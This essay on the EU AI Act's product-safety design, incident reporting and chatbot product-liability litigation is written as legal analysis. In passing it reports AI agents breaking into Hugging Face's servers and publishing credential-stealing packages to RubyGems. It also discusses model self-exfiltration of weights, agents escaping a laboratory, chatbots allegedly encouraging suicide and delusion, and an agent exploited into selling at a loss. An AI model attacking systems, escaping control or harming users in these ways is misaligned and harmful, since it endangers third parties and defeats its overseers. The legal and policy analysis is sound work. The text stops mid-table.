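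## How well does product-safety law work as the basis of the EU AI Act?

The European Union tried to set its rules for AI in advance with the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes it as product-safety legislation "at heart", because it treats AI systems as products that firms must make safe under one set of European requirements. The Act mainly copies a design that the EU already used for toys, lifts and medical devices. But the separate chapter on general-purpose models, which matters most for frontier AI, leaves out much of that design.

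### The New Legislative Framework

The EU's general method for product rules, the New Legislative Framework, dates from 2008. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, by Kaminski and Selbst, explains how it works.

Legislators write essential requirements, which state in broad terms what a product must achieve. A law on lifts, for example, can require a device that stops the car from falling but leave its design open. At the Commission's request, private European standards bodies then work out the technical details in harmonised standards. A manufacturer doesn't have to follow these standards, but if it does, the law presumes that its product meets the requirements the standards cover.

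Before selling the product, the manufacturer needs a conformity assessment, a check that the product and its paperwork meet the requirements. The manufacturer can often do this itself, but for some products it must use a notified body, an independent organisation whose competence a national authority has confirmed. The manufacturer then attaches the CE mark and can sell the product in all 27 member states. National market surveillance authorities then look for dangerous products and can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall them.

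This is much lighter than approval regulation, because no public authority has to examine the product before sale. The EU reasons, as with REACH, that the manufacturer is best placed to check the design and production process because it knows them in detail.

### A CV-screening system under the Act

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and leaves most others largely alone. Most of its provisions cover the "high-risk" systems in between. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain existing safety laws. It is also high-risk if its intended use falls within one of eight areas listed in an annex, such as education, border control and employment.

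*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies recruitment software as high-risk. The Act lets some providers (its word for developers) opt out of the high-risk category if their system performs only a minor task, but not if it profiles people, as a program that reads CVs and ranks job applicants almost certainly does.

The provider must first set up a risk-management process to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as the risk that the program marks down women, and reduce them to an "acceptable" level. Its data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom employers will use the program. This requirement addresses a known problem, in which developers build an algorithm with data from one population and customers then use it on another. The program must also be appropriately accurate, keep automatic logs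 and allow a person to oversee it. The provider writes instructions that tell employers how accurate the program is and when it is likely to go wrong.

The provider of recruitment software can carry out the conformity assessment itself, so no outsider has to look at the program before an employer uses it. The provider checks its quality-management system, technical documentation and plan for monitoring the program after sale. It then attaches the CE mark, registers the program in an EU database and keeps the documentation for ten years in case an authority asks for it.

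The employer has duties too. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the program, usually keep the logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the program. If the program seriously harms someone, the employer must stop using it and notify the provider and the authorities. The market surveillance authority can order the provider to fix or withdraw the program, and the provider risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its annual revenue, whichever is higher. A rejected applicant can complain to the authority and in some cases demand an explanation, but the Act doesn't give the applicant a right to sue.

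None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in June 2026, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the annex, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that older safety laws cover.

The delay gives the standards bodies time they needed. According to Nannini and colleagues, at the start of 2026 only the quality management standard had been through public consultation, and the other main standards were still working drafts. Without finished standards, a provider has to decide for itself what "sufficiently representative" means.

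### Why the Commission chose this method

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and based it on product law partly for a constitutional reason. The EU has only the powers that its member states have given it by treaty, and rules about what companies may sell fit well within its broad power to regulate the internal market. Smuha adds that common requirements prevent member states from imposing their own restrictions on AI that would divide the market. The Act's first article, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists improving the internal market and promoting the uptake of AI before protecting people. Kaminski and Selbst therefore think it is wrong to see the Act purely as an example of European caution.

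The Commission also had practical reasons for using product-safety law. Many AI systems would be parts of machines, toys or medical devices that already needed a conformity assessment, so manufacturers could add the AI checks to a procedure they knew. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission justified self-assessment for most other high-risk systems partly by saying that expertise in auditing AI was still developing. That was fair at the time, but a shortage of outside experts is also a reason to worry about what providers might miss when they assess their own systems.

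The EU could also use its existing inspectors. Regulation 2019/1020 gives market surveillance authorities their powers over products. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, any reference to a product in that regulation "shall be understood as including all AI systems" that the Act covers (European Commission's *Article 74*). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 156* says this surveillance system should apply "in its entirety". Article 79, published by ai-act-law.eu, extends the term "product presenting a risk" to AI systems that threaten fundamental rights, as well as those that threaten health or safety.

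The legislature therefore widened an old law while copying its design. This dealt with scope effectively, because a company that offers a CV-screening program over the internet cannot escape inspection by arguing that software isn't a product, an argument still open under the General Product Safety Regulation. But it did not give inspectors a way to test the software. An official who knows how to check a toy for sharp edges has to learn a different skill to find out whether a program discriminates.

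### The separate chapter on models

Kaminski and Selbst point out that the Act's original scheme was designed for AI that one company develops and another uses for a particular purpose. That purpose determines whether the system is high-risk, what data it needs and how accurate it should be. For example, an assessor can check whether a CV-screening program's data represent job applicants. A model that also translates poetry and writes software has no comparable population to check its data against, and no single measure of its accuracy.

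If legislators had regulated general-purpose models only once someone used them for a high-risk purpose, they would have missed dangers that come from the models' general abilities, such as skill at breaking into computers. If they had instead treated every general-purpose model as high-risk, developers would have had to assess thousands of uses they knew nothing about.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the bill was still under negotiation. The following month, the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, announced its version of the bill, which included new provisions on general-purpose AI. The negotiators eventually kept the bill and added a chapter on general-purpose AI that imitated some of the Act's existing concepts but relied on different institutions and methods of enforcement.

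Under this chapter, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers that publish their weights under an open-source licence are exempt from some of these duties.

The stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform. Kaminski and Selbst cite a 2025 count by Epoch AI, a research group, which found about 20 models above that threshold. The Commission can also designate other models, using criteria such as how many people use them. The provider of a model with systemic risk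 must:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against cyber attacks.

Publishing the weights does not exempt a provider from these duties.

The chapter keeps the broad requirements of the New Legislative Framework but has no conformity assessment, notified bodies or CE mark for models. The main guide to compliance has so far been a voluntary code of practice rather than harmonised standards. Independent experts helped write the code, which was published in July 2025. The Commission's AI Office supervises developers directly, so this part of the Act resembles the supervision of a few large companies more than the inspection of goods in shops. Kaminski and Selbst found a remnant of the original scheme in two articles that presume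 a model to be "in conformity" if its provider follows official standards or specifications, even though the Act never requires a conformity assessment for models.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require a provider to reduce a risk. After a "structured dialogue", it can make the provider's commitments binding. If necessary, it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

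A developer can read these duties in advance, whereas Anthropic had no published criteria when it received Lutnick's letter. The Commission also has options between doing nothing and shutting a model down, which Rasser found missing in the American case. But the Act does not specify how much systemic risk is too much, so the AI Office has to decide, and like every other regulator, it lacks reliable tests.

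### Safety and fundamental rights

*The EU AI Act* (Almada and Petit, 2025) argues that the Act combines two traditions of EU law, product safety and the protection of fundamental rights, and that this can fail if it ignores the structural differences between them. The paper examines three familiar problems with regulating technology: law tends to lag behind inventions, regulators see a new technology through the concepts they already use, and institutions tend to keep their established habits.

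Product-safety law and fundamental-rights law treat small risks differently. Product-safety law allows a toy that very occasionally hurts a child, if the probability and severity of the injury are low enough. The AI Act also defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. But Kaminski and Selbst observe that the test under EU fundamental-rights law is normally whether someone has violated a right, not whether the harm exceeds some level. A CV-screening program might therefore have an acceptable overall error rate and still discriminate unlawfully against a particular applicant. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, similarly concludes that it may be difficult to establish through conventional conformity assessments whether a system respects human rights.

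The Act is also less strict about rights than about physical safety. An AI system that is part of a lift or a medical device goes through the assessment required by the law on that product, which can involve an outside body. But providers can certify their own systems for deciding who gets a job interview or a welfare benefit. The EU's data-protection regulators asked for outside assessment during the drafting but did not get it. Kaminski and Selbst are even more surprised that providers may certify their own AI for critical infrastructure.

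They also question who will set and enforce the rules. They call the Act a "legal exoskeleton" because it has a hard shell of procedures and fines, while private standards bodies fill in much of the content. Engineers are well qualified to decide how strong a lift cable should be, but they have no special authority to decide how much bias is acceptable in hiring. Even so, a standard on that subject could in practice settle the question for most companies. Enforcement may vary too, because governments have chosen very different authorities. By late 2024, Finland planned to rely on ten existing market surveillance authorities, while an Italian bill named the national cybersecurity agency.

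These are strong criticisms of the high-risk category. They apply less to frontier models, because preventing epidemics and attacks on infrastructure is closer to the traditional work of safety regulators than preventing discrimination. But the objection about private rule-making still applies, since the code of practice determines much of what the chapter on models requires.

### Value chains and AI agents

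The Act divides responsibility between the provider of a model, the provider of a system that uses the model, and the deployer. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a paper for the think tank CERRE, argues that real supply chains are more complicated. A recruitment company might fine-tune an open model to read CVs, rent a second model to write emails, and obtain both through a cloud platform. The Act hardly mentions such platforms, although they host many models and could help to detect problems.

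If an update to one of the models makes the recruitment program worse after it is sold, the company may not have the information to find out why. The Act requires many suppliers of high-risk systems to agree in writing to provide help, but it does not require the provider of a model without systemic risk to tell the companies that use the model about serious incidents. Meyers and colleagues recommend keeping one company mainly responsible before sale and requiring everyone in the supply chain to share information afterwards.

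They also object to the 10²⁵ threshold, because distillation and fine-tuning can make smaller models very capable. The Commission can partly address this by designating further models and changing the threshold, provided that officials notice such models in time. Amazon and Microsoft, which both run large cloud platforms, supported the research. That is a reason to read the paper carefully, although its proposals could increase the responsibilities of such platforms.

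Agents put more strain on the scheme because they carry out long tasks by themselves. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes that a system's limits can be defined when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company's role is clear. Their example is an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in its office. Claude found suppliers for drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to anyone who asked. At one point it proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. When the Wall Street Journal tried a later version, it gave away a PlayStation and lost more than $1,000.

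The stakes in the vending machine example were low, but it is useful because the problems developed over weeks, as the agent dealt with people who had learned to exploit it. A check before sale could easily have missed these problems. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the Act's approach is arguably suitable for conventional AI and even for generative AI, which produces text or images on request, but they doubt that regulators who inspect a system only occasionally can oversee agents effectively.

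Nannini and colleagues are more optimistic about scope. They show that an agent meets every part of the Act's definition of an AI system, which legislators based on function so that it would not go out of date. The Act's requirements are harder to meet. A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification unless it planned and documented the change in the original assessment, an exception similar to the FDA's for medical devices. But an agent's behaviour may drift as it accumulates memories and adjusts to feedback. If the provider can't trace the drift, it can't tell whether the system is still the one it assessed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently comply with the Act.

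That conclusion could also count in the Act's favour, since a company that cannot say how its recruitment agent has changed since testing probably should not be selling it to employers. The more serious problem is that the Act's main requirements for systems don't apply to agents that do not count as high-risk, even if those agents can do a lot of damage.

### The case for the method

Some of the Act's critics see advantages in its basic method. Meyers and colleagues praise its general principles, which companies put into practice in dialogue with the authorities. This lets companies comply in different ways and leaves room for new technology, so it should cost less than detailed rules that soon become outdated. Kaminski and Selbst cite commentators who fear that the Act's reliance on technical standards for fundamental rights will damage the New Legislative Framework, but who accept that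 the framework has otherwise worked well for product safety.

The rights objection also has a partial answer. The Act is only one of the laws that protect a rejected job applicant. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people rights over their personal data that they can enforce in court, and employers remain subject to discrimination law. One law can reasonably make providers test their programs and keep records while others compensate or protect individuals. The records may help an applicant who brings a case under another law, but the applicant may struggle to get them, because the Act makes most of the documentation available to authorities and not to the public.

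The product-safety method works best for AI inside a physical product, where the purpose is clear and the manufacturer already deals with safety inspectors. It is less suitable for a CV-screening program, but still useful if other laws protect the applicant's rights. For general-purpose models, the legislators gave up conformity assessment, the central part of the method. Their decision is good evidence that a scheme built on intended purpose could not be extended to such models.

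### Is a cyber attack "serious harm to property"?

Incident reporting shows what can go wrong when legislators reuse a definition from the older part of the scheme. The purpose of reporting is to give regulators an early warning of dangerous patterns and to make providers accountable, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers high-risk systems. Developers of models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to one of four outcomes:

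- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators wrote this definition for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the chapter on models. The paper then applies the definition to the Hugging Face breach. Nobody was physically hurt, the company is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and there is no public sign of a sufficiently serious violation of rights. The remaining category is harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects in the context of AI systems. If so, the Act's wording would not require the developer of a model that broke into another company's servers to report the breach.

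A broader reading of "property" might not be enough. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the draft guidance on high-risk systems considers how permanent the damage is, and Hugging Face was able to rebuild its servers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, passed in the same year as the AI Act, expressly treats some destruction of data as damage. A court could infer that legislators would have mentioned data in the AI Act too if they had meant to include it. The draft guidance does not settle the matter because, as Freshfields points out, it does not cover the separate duty on providers of models.

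The Commission has tried to close the gap through its guidelines on general-purpose models. These treat "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. Their examples include cyber attacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights, which means copying them out of a secure environment. The Institute argues that "self" shows the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The code of practice is clearer, because it requires signatories, including OpenAI, to report a serious breach if their model's involvement led to it directly or indirectly. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a provider has five days to report such a breach, compared with two days for disrupted infrastructure and fifteen for serious harm to property.

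Neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court. The Institute makes a good case that the EU's Court of Justice should accept the Commission's reading, because the court interprets laws in light of their purpose, and a reporting system for frontier models would be of little use if it left out most cyber attacks. But the Commission is in effect adding a fifth outcome to a list of four, which goes further than choosing between meanings of an ambiguous word. A developer that had not signed the code would have a reasonable argument against the Commission's reading.

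The duty also depends on whether the Act covers the model. Broadly, it covers models that a company has placed on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before then. OpenAI's duty to report the Hugging Face attack was clearer because the attack involved both the unreleased internal model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 9 July, two days before the break-in began. The Institute argues that the report then had to cover the internal model too, since it would otherwise have left out the main attacker. If the attack had involved only internal models, OpenAI might have had no duty to report it.

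OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office but did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The Institute suggests that uncertainty about the law may partly explain the lack of reporting. The AI Office's knowledge of such attacks depends heavily on how each developer interprets the definition.

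The Institute wants the Commission to clarify that attacks by a model count, and to cover near misses that reveal a significant increase in risk. It also suggests rewarding companies that report, as aviation regulators do by protecting people who report mistakes from punishment. In separate recommendations for California's frontier AI law, it proposes a list of observable events that developers would have to report whether or not they caused harm, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyber attack by itself.

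Product-safety law already requires companies to report dangers they discover. American manufacturers, for example, must report dangerous defects to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The AI Act similarly requires the provider of a high-risk system to inform the authorities when it learns that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but the legislators did not include that duty in the chapter on general-purpose AI models.

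## Is an AI model a product when someone sues over an injury?

Product liability lets injured people sue even if no regulator can recall what hurt them. To claim strict liability, American plaintiffs generally must show that a defective "product" injured them. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, and if judges agree, the families now suing the company will have to rely on negligence and other claims. European legislators have removed most of this doubt by including software in the definition of a product.

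### Three kinds of defect

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's intended design, like the crumbling wheel on MacPherson's Buick. It has a design defect if it is too dangerous even when made exactly as planned. Some courts ask whether the design was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Others ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury without costing too much or making the product much less useful. A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn people about a foreseeable danger, as when a medicine's label omits a serious side effect.

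Liability is strictest for manufacturing defects, where the maker has to pay however careful it was. A judge who compares alternative designs, or considers whether a warning was adequate, is largely deciding whether the maker's choices were reasonable. Calling a chatbot a product therefore helps a plaintiff less than "strict liability" suggests.

Developers seldom produce a single bad copy of a model, since every copy has the same weights. If a model's answer breaks its developer's written rules, a court would probably treat the fault as a design defect, because every copy would share it. A plaintiff could still argue that it is a manufacturing defect, because the developer did not intend that answer.

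Design claims are difficult because nobody can point to the particular weights that produced a harmful answer and propose better ones. Plaintiffs therefore tend to criticise decisions people made around the model, such as not checking users' ages or not ending a dangerous conversation. They may also try to present a developer's newer, safer model as proof that the old one was badly designed. Mondaq's *No Duty To Innovate* describes a California Supreme Court decision that limits this tactic. Patients had accused the drug company Gilead of delaying a safer HIV medicine to protect its profits from an older one. They did not claim that the older drug was defective, and the court refused to impose a duty to bring out the safer one sooner, partly because juries would be judging provisional scientific decisions with hindsight. A family suing over a chatbot could distinguish the case by showing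 that a safer design was already practical when the company supplied the old one.

Developers can easily add warnings, and they commonly tell users that a chatbot's answers may be wrong. That warning does little for a lonely teenager who is becoming dependent on the chatbot.

### Why courts hesitated over software

Most states took their rule of strict liability from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that the American Law Institute published in 1965. It does not define "product", but its examples are physical things such as a car, a water heater and a chair. The Institute's third version defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". It also includes other things, such as electricity, if their distribution and use are similar enough. A plaintiff could argue by analogy that software qualifies too, but courts have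 typically viewed software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

Judges also did not want to impose strict liability for ideas. They rejected claims over a stabbing allegedly inspired by a video game and a death blamed on *Dungeons & Dragons* books. A court can treat a book as a product if its binding contains poison, but not if a reader is hurt by following its advice.

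In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked after consulting an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use charts as technical tools, much like a compass. The judges thought software that fails to do what its designers intended might also count as a product.

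A chatbot could go in either group. It works like the chart when it calculates a dose of medicine and is closer to the book when it discusses the meaning of life, and the same model sometimes does both in one conversation.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted to it and attached to one character. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with that chatbot. Garcia sued Character Technologies, which made the app, its two founders, and Google, their former employer.

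The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim. Conway let most of the claims go ahead in her *Order* (2025), issued on 21 May.

Conway separated the complaint's claims about content, such as the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide, from its claims about design. The design claims were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and used characters programmed with human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway held that Character.AI was a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions within it. She relied partly on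 a Florida case in which a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft had hit someone. The trial judge there treated Lyft's app as a product because the complaint was that its design distracted the driver, not that it contained harmful ideas.

Later summaries differ on how much this settled. Mealey's *Judge* (2025) reported that a chatbot "constitutes a product under Florida law" and that its outputs are not protected speech. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* keeps the distinction between design and expression, and is more accurate. Conway wrote only that she was "not prepared to hold" that the outputs were speech at that point in the case. She did not rule that they fall outside the First Amendment, so the companies remained free to raise the argument again.

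The order also concerns an app, but its treatment of Google, which Garcia accused of supplying a component, comes closest to addressing the underlying model. Under Florida law, a component's maker can be liable if the component was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it and the integration made the finished product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and the computing power to run the model, and that the model's human-like manner made the app defective. Conway found these allegations sufficient. On that reasoning, a developer that supplies a model for another company's chatbot could be liable for the model, although renting out a standard model without helping to integrate it might not be enough.

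Conway's line between design and expression will be difficult to apply. A chatbot's human manner is a design choice, but users encounter it only as words. Conway reasoned that Setzer's harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, and a lawyer could argue the same about almost any harmful sentence from a model. If courts readily accept this argument, the exclusion for ideas will have little effect on chatbots. A stricter judge might require proof that an age check or filter would have prevented the injury regardless of what the chatbot wrote.

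Conway's approach to analogy is sounder. The companies compared their chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media, both of which have received First Amendment protection. She replied that the decision depends on *how* the chatbots are similar, not on whether they are, and that the companies had not explained this. Sunstein likewise insists that legal analogies rest on a principle.

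Garcia's negligence claim did not depend on whether the app was a product. Conway accepted that the defendants owed a duty of care because they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app to the public. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts a similar claim against social media companies, in which a California jury found in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed addictive features that harmed young users.

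In January 2026 Garcia and the defendants agreed to settle, without publishing the terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective. No appeals court reviewed the order, so other judges may follow it but don't have to.

### *Raine* and the cases against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they claimed wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They also pointed to an alternative design, alleging that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. That is a better design claim than a general complaint that ChatGPT is dangerous, because a jury can consider what the change would have cost and whether it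 would have worked.

OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's argument that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. The company also blamed misuse because its terms forbid users to ask for advice about suicide, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The misuse defence is weak where the maker could foresee the misuse, and OpenAI evidently foresaw this one because it wrote a rule against it. Its argument about causation is more serious, and classifying ChatGPT as a product would not settle whether it caused the death.

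Other families followed with their own suits. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) dealt with a petition to bring *Raine* and similar suits before one judge, and National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that twelve cases were coordinated in February. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports about two dozen by July, when lawyers told the judge to expect at least 50. Focal News, a small local outlet, counted 33 on 1 December in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The group is officially named "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but the name does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product, and there appears to be no reported ruling on that yet. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes families who are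 still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

Some of the victims never used ChatGPT. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and lawyers for both estates say the chatbot fed his delusion that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled that a pending state suit over Adams's death was not enough reason to dismiss the federal suit over Soelberg's. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the judge thought a model might encourage harm to others without equally encouraging self-harm. The two estates may therefore have to prove different defects in ChatGPT.

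In lawsuits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI has made its most direct argument that ChatGPT is not a product. The attacker killed eight people, six of them at the school. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account eight months earlier over conversations about gun violence, but did not tell the police. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss all 41 suits, arguing that ChatGPT is a dynamic online service rather than a static, tangible product, and that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations.

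One of the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs instead compares OpenAI's duty to a psychotherapist's duty to protect people whom a patient threatens. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. The analogy fits the complaint's focus on what OpenAI's staff knew and failed to report, since they could have reported it without redesigning the model. But therapists have this duty because they have a close professional relationship with each patient, and OpenAI has nothing like that with most of its users. The judge may not decide either question, because OpenAI has also asked her to send the dispute to British Columbia.

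OpenAI's distinction between static products and dynamic services is not very persuasive. Because a hosted model changes and OpenAI supplies it continuously, the company has more control over safety than a carmaker has after a sale. That control strengthens the usual reasons for making the supplier responsible. Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Google has made a similar argument in its own suit, claiming that a chatbot's dynamic outputs are unsuitable for product liability. That argument is more plausible because a complaint about outputs concerns particular words, which courts have long excluded from product liability.

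State governments have mostly avoided the question of whether an AI model is a product. In October 2026 eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own state courts, alleging mainly that it had falsely claimed its products were safe. The suits also cite the Hugging Face breach, and Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A company can mislead people about a service as easily as about a product, so those suits do not depend on the answer.

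### Writing software into the definition

In 2024, the European Union replaced its 1985 product-liability law with Directive 2024/2853, which expressly includes software among products. Its recitals mention AI systems and make clear that software counts whether customers install it or use it through the cloud. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) adds that the directive covers people who substantially modify an AI system.

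Besides widening the scope of product liability, the EU's legislators changed the rules on defects and proof. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and judges must consider its ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer normally escapes liability for a defect that arose after sale, but not if the defect came from its software updates or its failure to supply security updates. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, a judge can presume the defect, or its link to the injury, once the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption, but it helps families who cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer.

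It is less clear whether a model supplied on its own is a product. Under the directive's recitals, "information", including the content of digital files and mere source code, is not a product, and a developer might argue that a file of weights is information. Weights are probably better seen as a working part of software, because a computer uses them to produce results and nobody reads them. The directive also covers intangible components, so a developer that supplies a model for another company's chatbot could be liable alongside that company. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

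Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised harm to mental health, damage to property, or loss of data. Property and data that people use exclusively for professional purposes do not count. Setzer's mother could have brought such a claim, but Hugging Face could not, because it is a company. American product law also gives limited help to victims who suffer no physical harm. A federal court in New York dismissed claims of addiction to online platforms because New York law requires a physical injury, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

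Britain may follow the EU. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 already imposes strict liability for defective products, but its drafters had physical goods in mind. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, opened a consultation that runs until 14 January 2027. *Product liability* provisionally proposes to define products to include software and AI systems, and to treat a product as supplied however it reaches the customer. The proposals would also let people claim compensation for lost data, create a new framework for psychiatric harm, and allow a rebuttable presumption of defect where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain.

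The key proposals refer to AI systems and do not list models separately. That would be enough for a claim over a chatbot, which is a system as normally defined. It would be open to argument whether the proposals cover a developer that publishes a model's weights and lets other people build the system. The Commission also wants to clarify who is liable when someone substantially modifies a product after supply, which will matter most for models with published weights. It expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to pass a law.

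In the United States, Senator Durbin has proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product-liability concepts to AI at the federal level. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, released a more detailed text for state legislatures. Its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would define a frontier AI model as a product, even if customers receive it as a service, and its developer as the manufacturer.

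The bill sets a threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk, in brackets so that each state can choose its own number. The threshold is used to identify frontier developers, but the bill defines a frontier model by its capabilities. The model must be able to work in at least two areas, such as language and planning, and to cause death, serious injury, severe psychological harm or major disruption of infrastructure if it operated without meaningful human control. Anyone who develops such a model counts as a frontier developer, however little computing power they used. A fairly ordinary chatbot could meet this definition, since severe psychological harm satisfies the harm requirement.

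The bill keeps the usual tests of defect but lists factors for judges to consider. One is whether people had a genuine ability to understand, direct and override the model in time to prevent the harm. With an interactive model, people might approve each action. With a more independent one, they might monitor it live and have the power to intervene. A control that is impractical in real conditions does not protect the developer. Judges would also consider security, safeguards against misuse, and the quality and independence of testing before release. These questions are sensible, but a jury would have to answer them without reliable measurements, which regulators also lack.

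Under the rule on substantial alteration, a developer escapes liability if it proves that someone else changed the model in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the change caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning does not count as a substantial alteration, nor does any modification that the developer should have known its release would make possible. People regularly train the restrictions out of published models, so a developer that publishes weights could remain liable for what strangers later do with them. That would give developers a strong reason to withhold the most dangerous weights, and perhaps many harmless ones.

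Two other provisions would change the results of cases like *Garcia*. One would count harmful outputs as the product of the model, which would remove the distinction between design and expression. The other would bar developers from arguing in their defense that the model acted autonomously. A state can define "product" as it likes in its own law, but the First Amendment would still apply, so the bill would probably move the dispute over a model's words to the constitutional question that Conway left open.

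The bill is less clear about harm a model causes before its release. Product liability normally applies to people who sell or distribute a product, and the bill does not expressly remove that condition. A company injured by agents that escaped from a developer's laboratory might prove that the model was a "product" and still lose because the developer had not sold or distributed it.

### Blasting and toxic storage

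An older doctrine, strict liability for "abnormally dangerous activities", does not depend on whether something is a product. Under it, a company that blasts rock with dynamite has to pay for the damage even if it took every reasonable precaution. In 1983, the New Jersey Supreme Court applied it to companies whose mercury waste had polluted a creek. The doctrine protects neighbours as well as customers and does not require a sale or a defect, so it could apply to a model that is still in testing.

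The second *Restatement* lists six factors for judges to weigh. They apply very differently to a hacking test and to a chatbot:

| Factor | Hacking test that escapes containment | Ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| High degree of risk | Arguable, since the agents are attempting to break into systems | Low in most conversations |
| Likelihood that the harm will be great | Depends on the model's abilities | Occasionally fatal, usually to one or a few people |
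| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Disputed | Care can reduce much of it |
| Not a matter of common usage | Favours strict liability, because few companies do it | Counts against strict liability |
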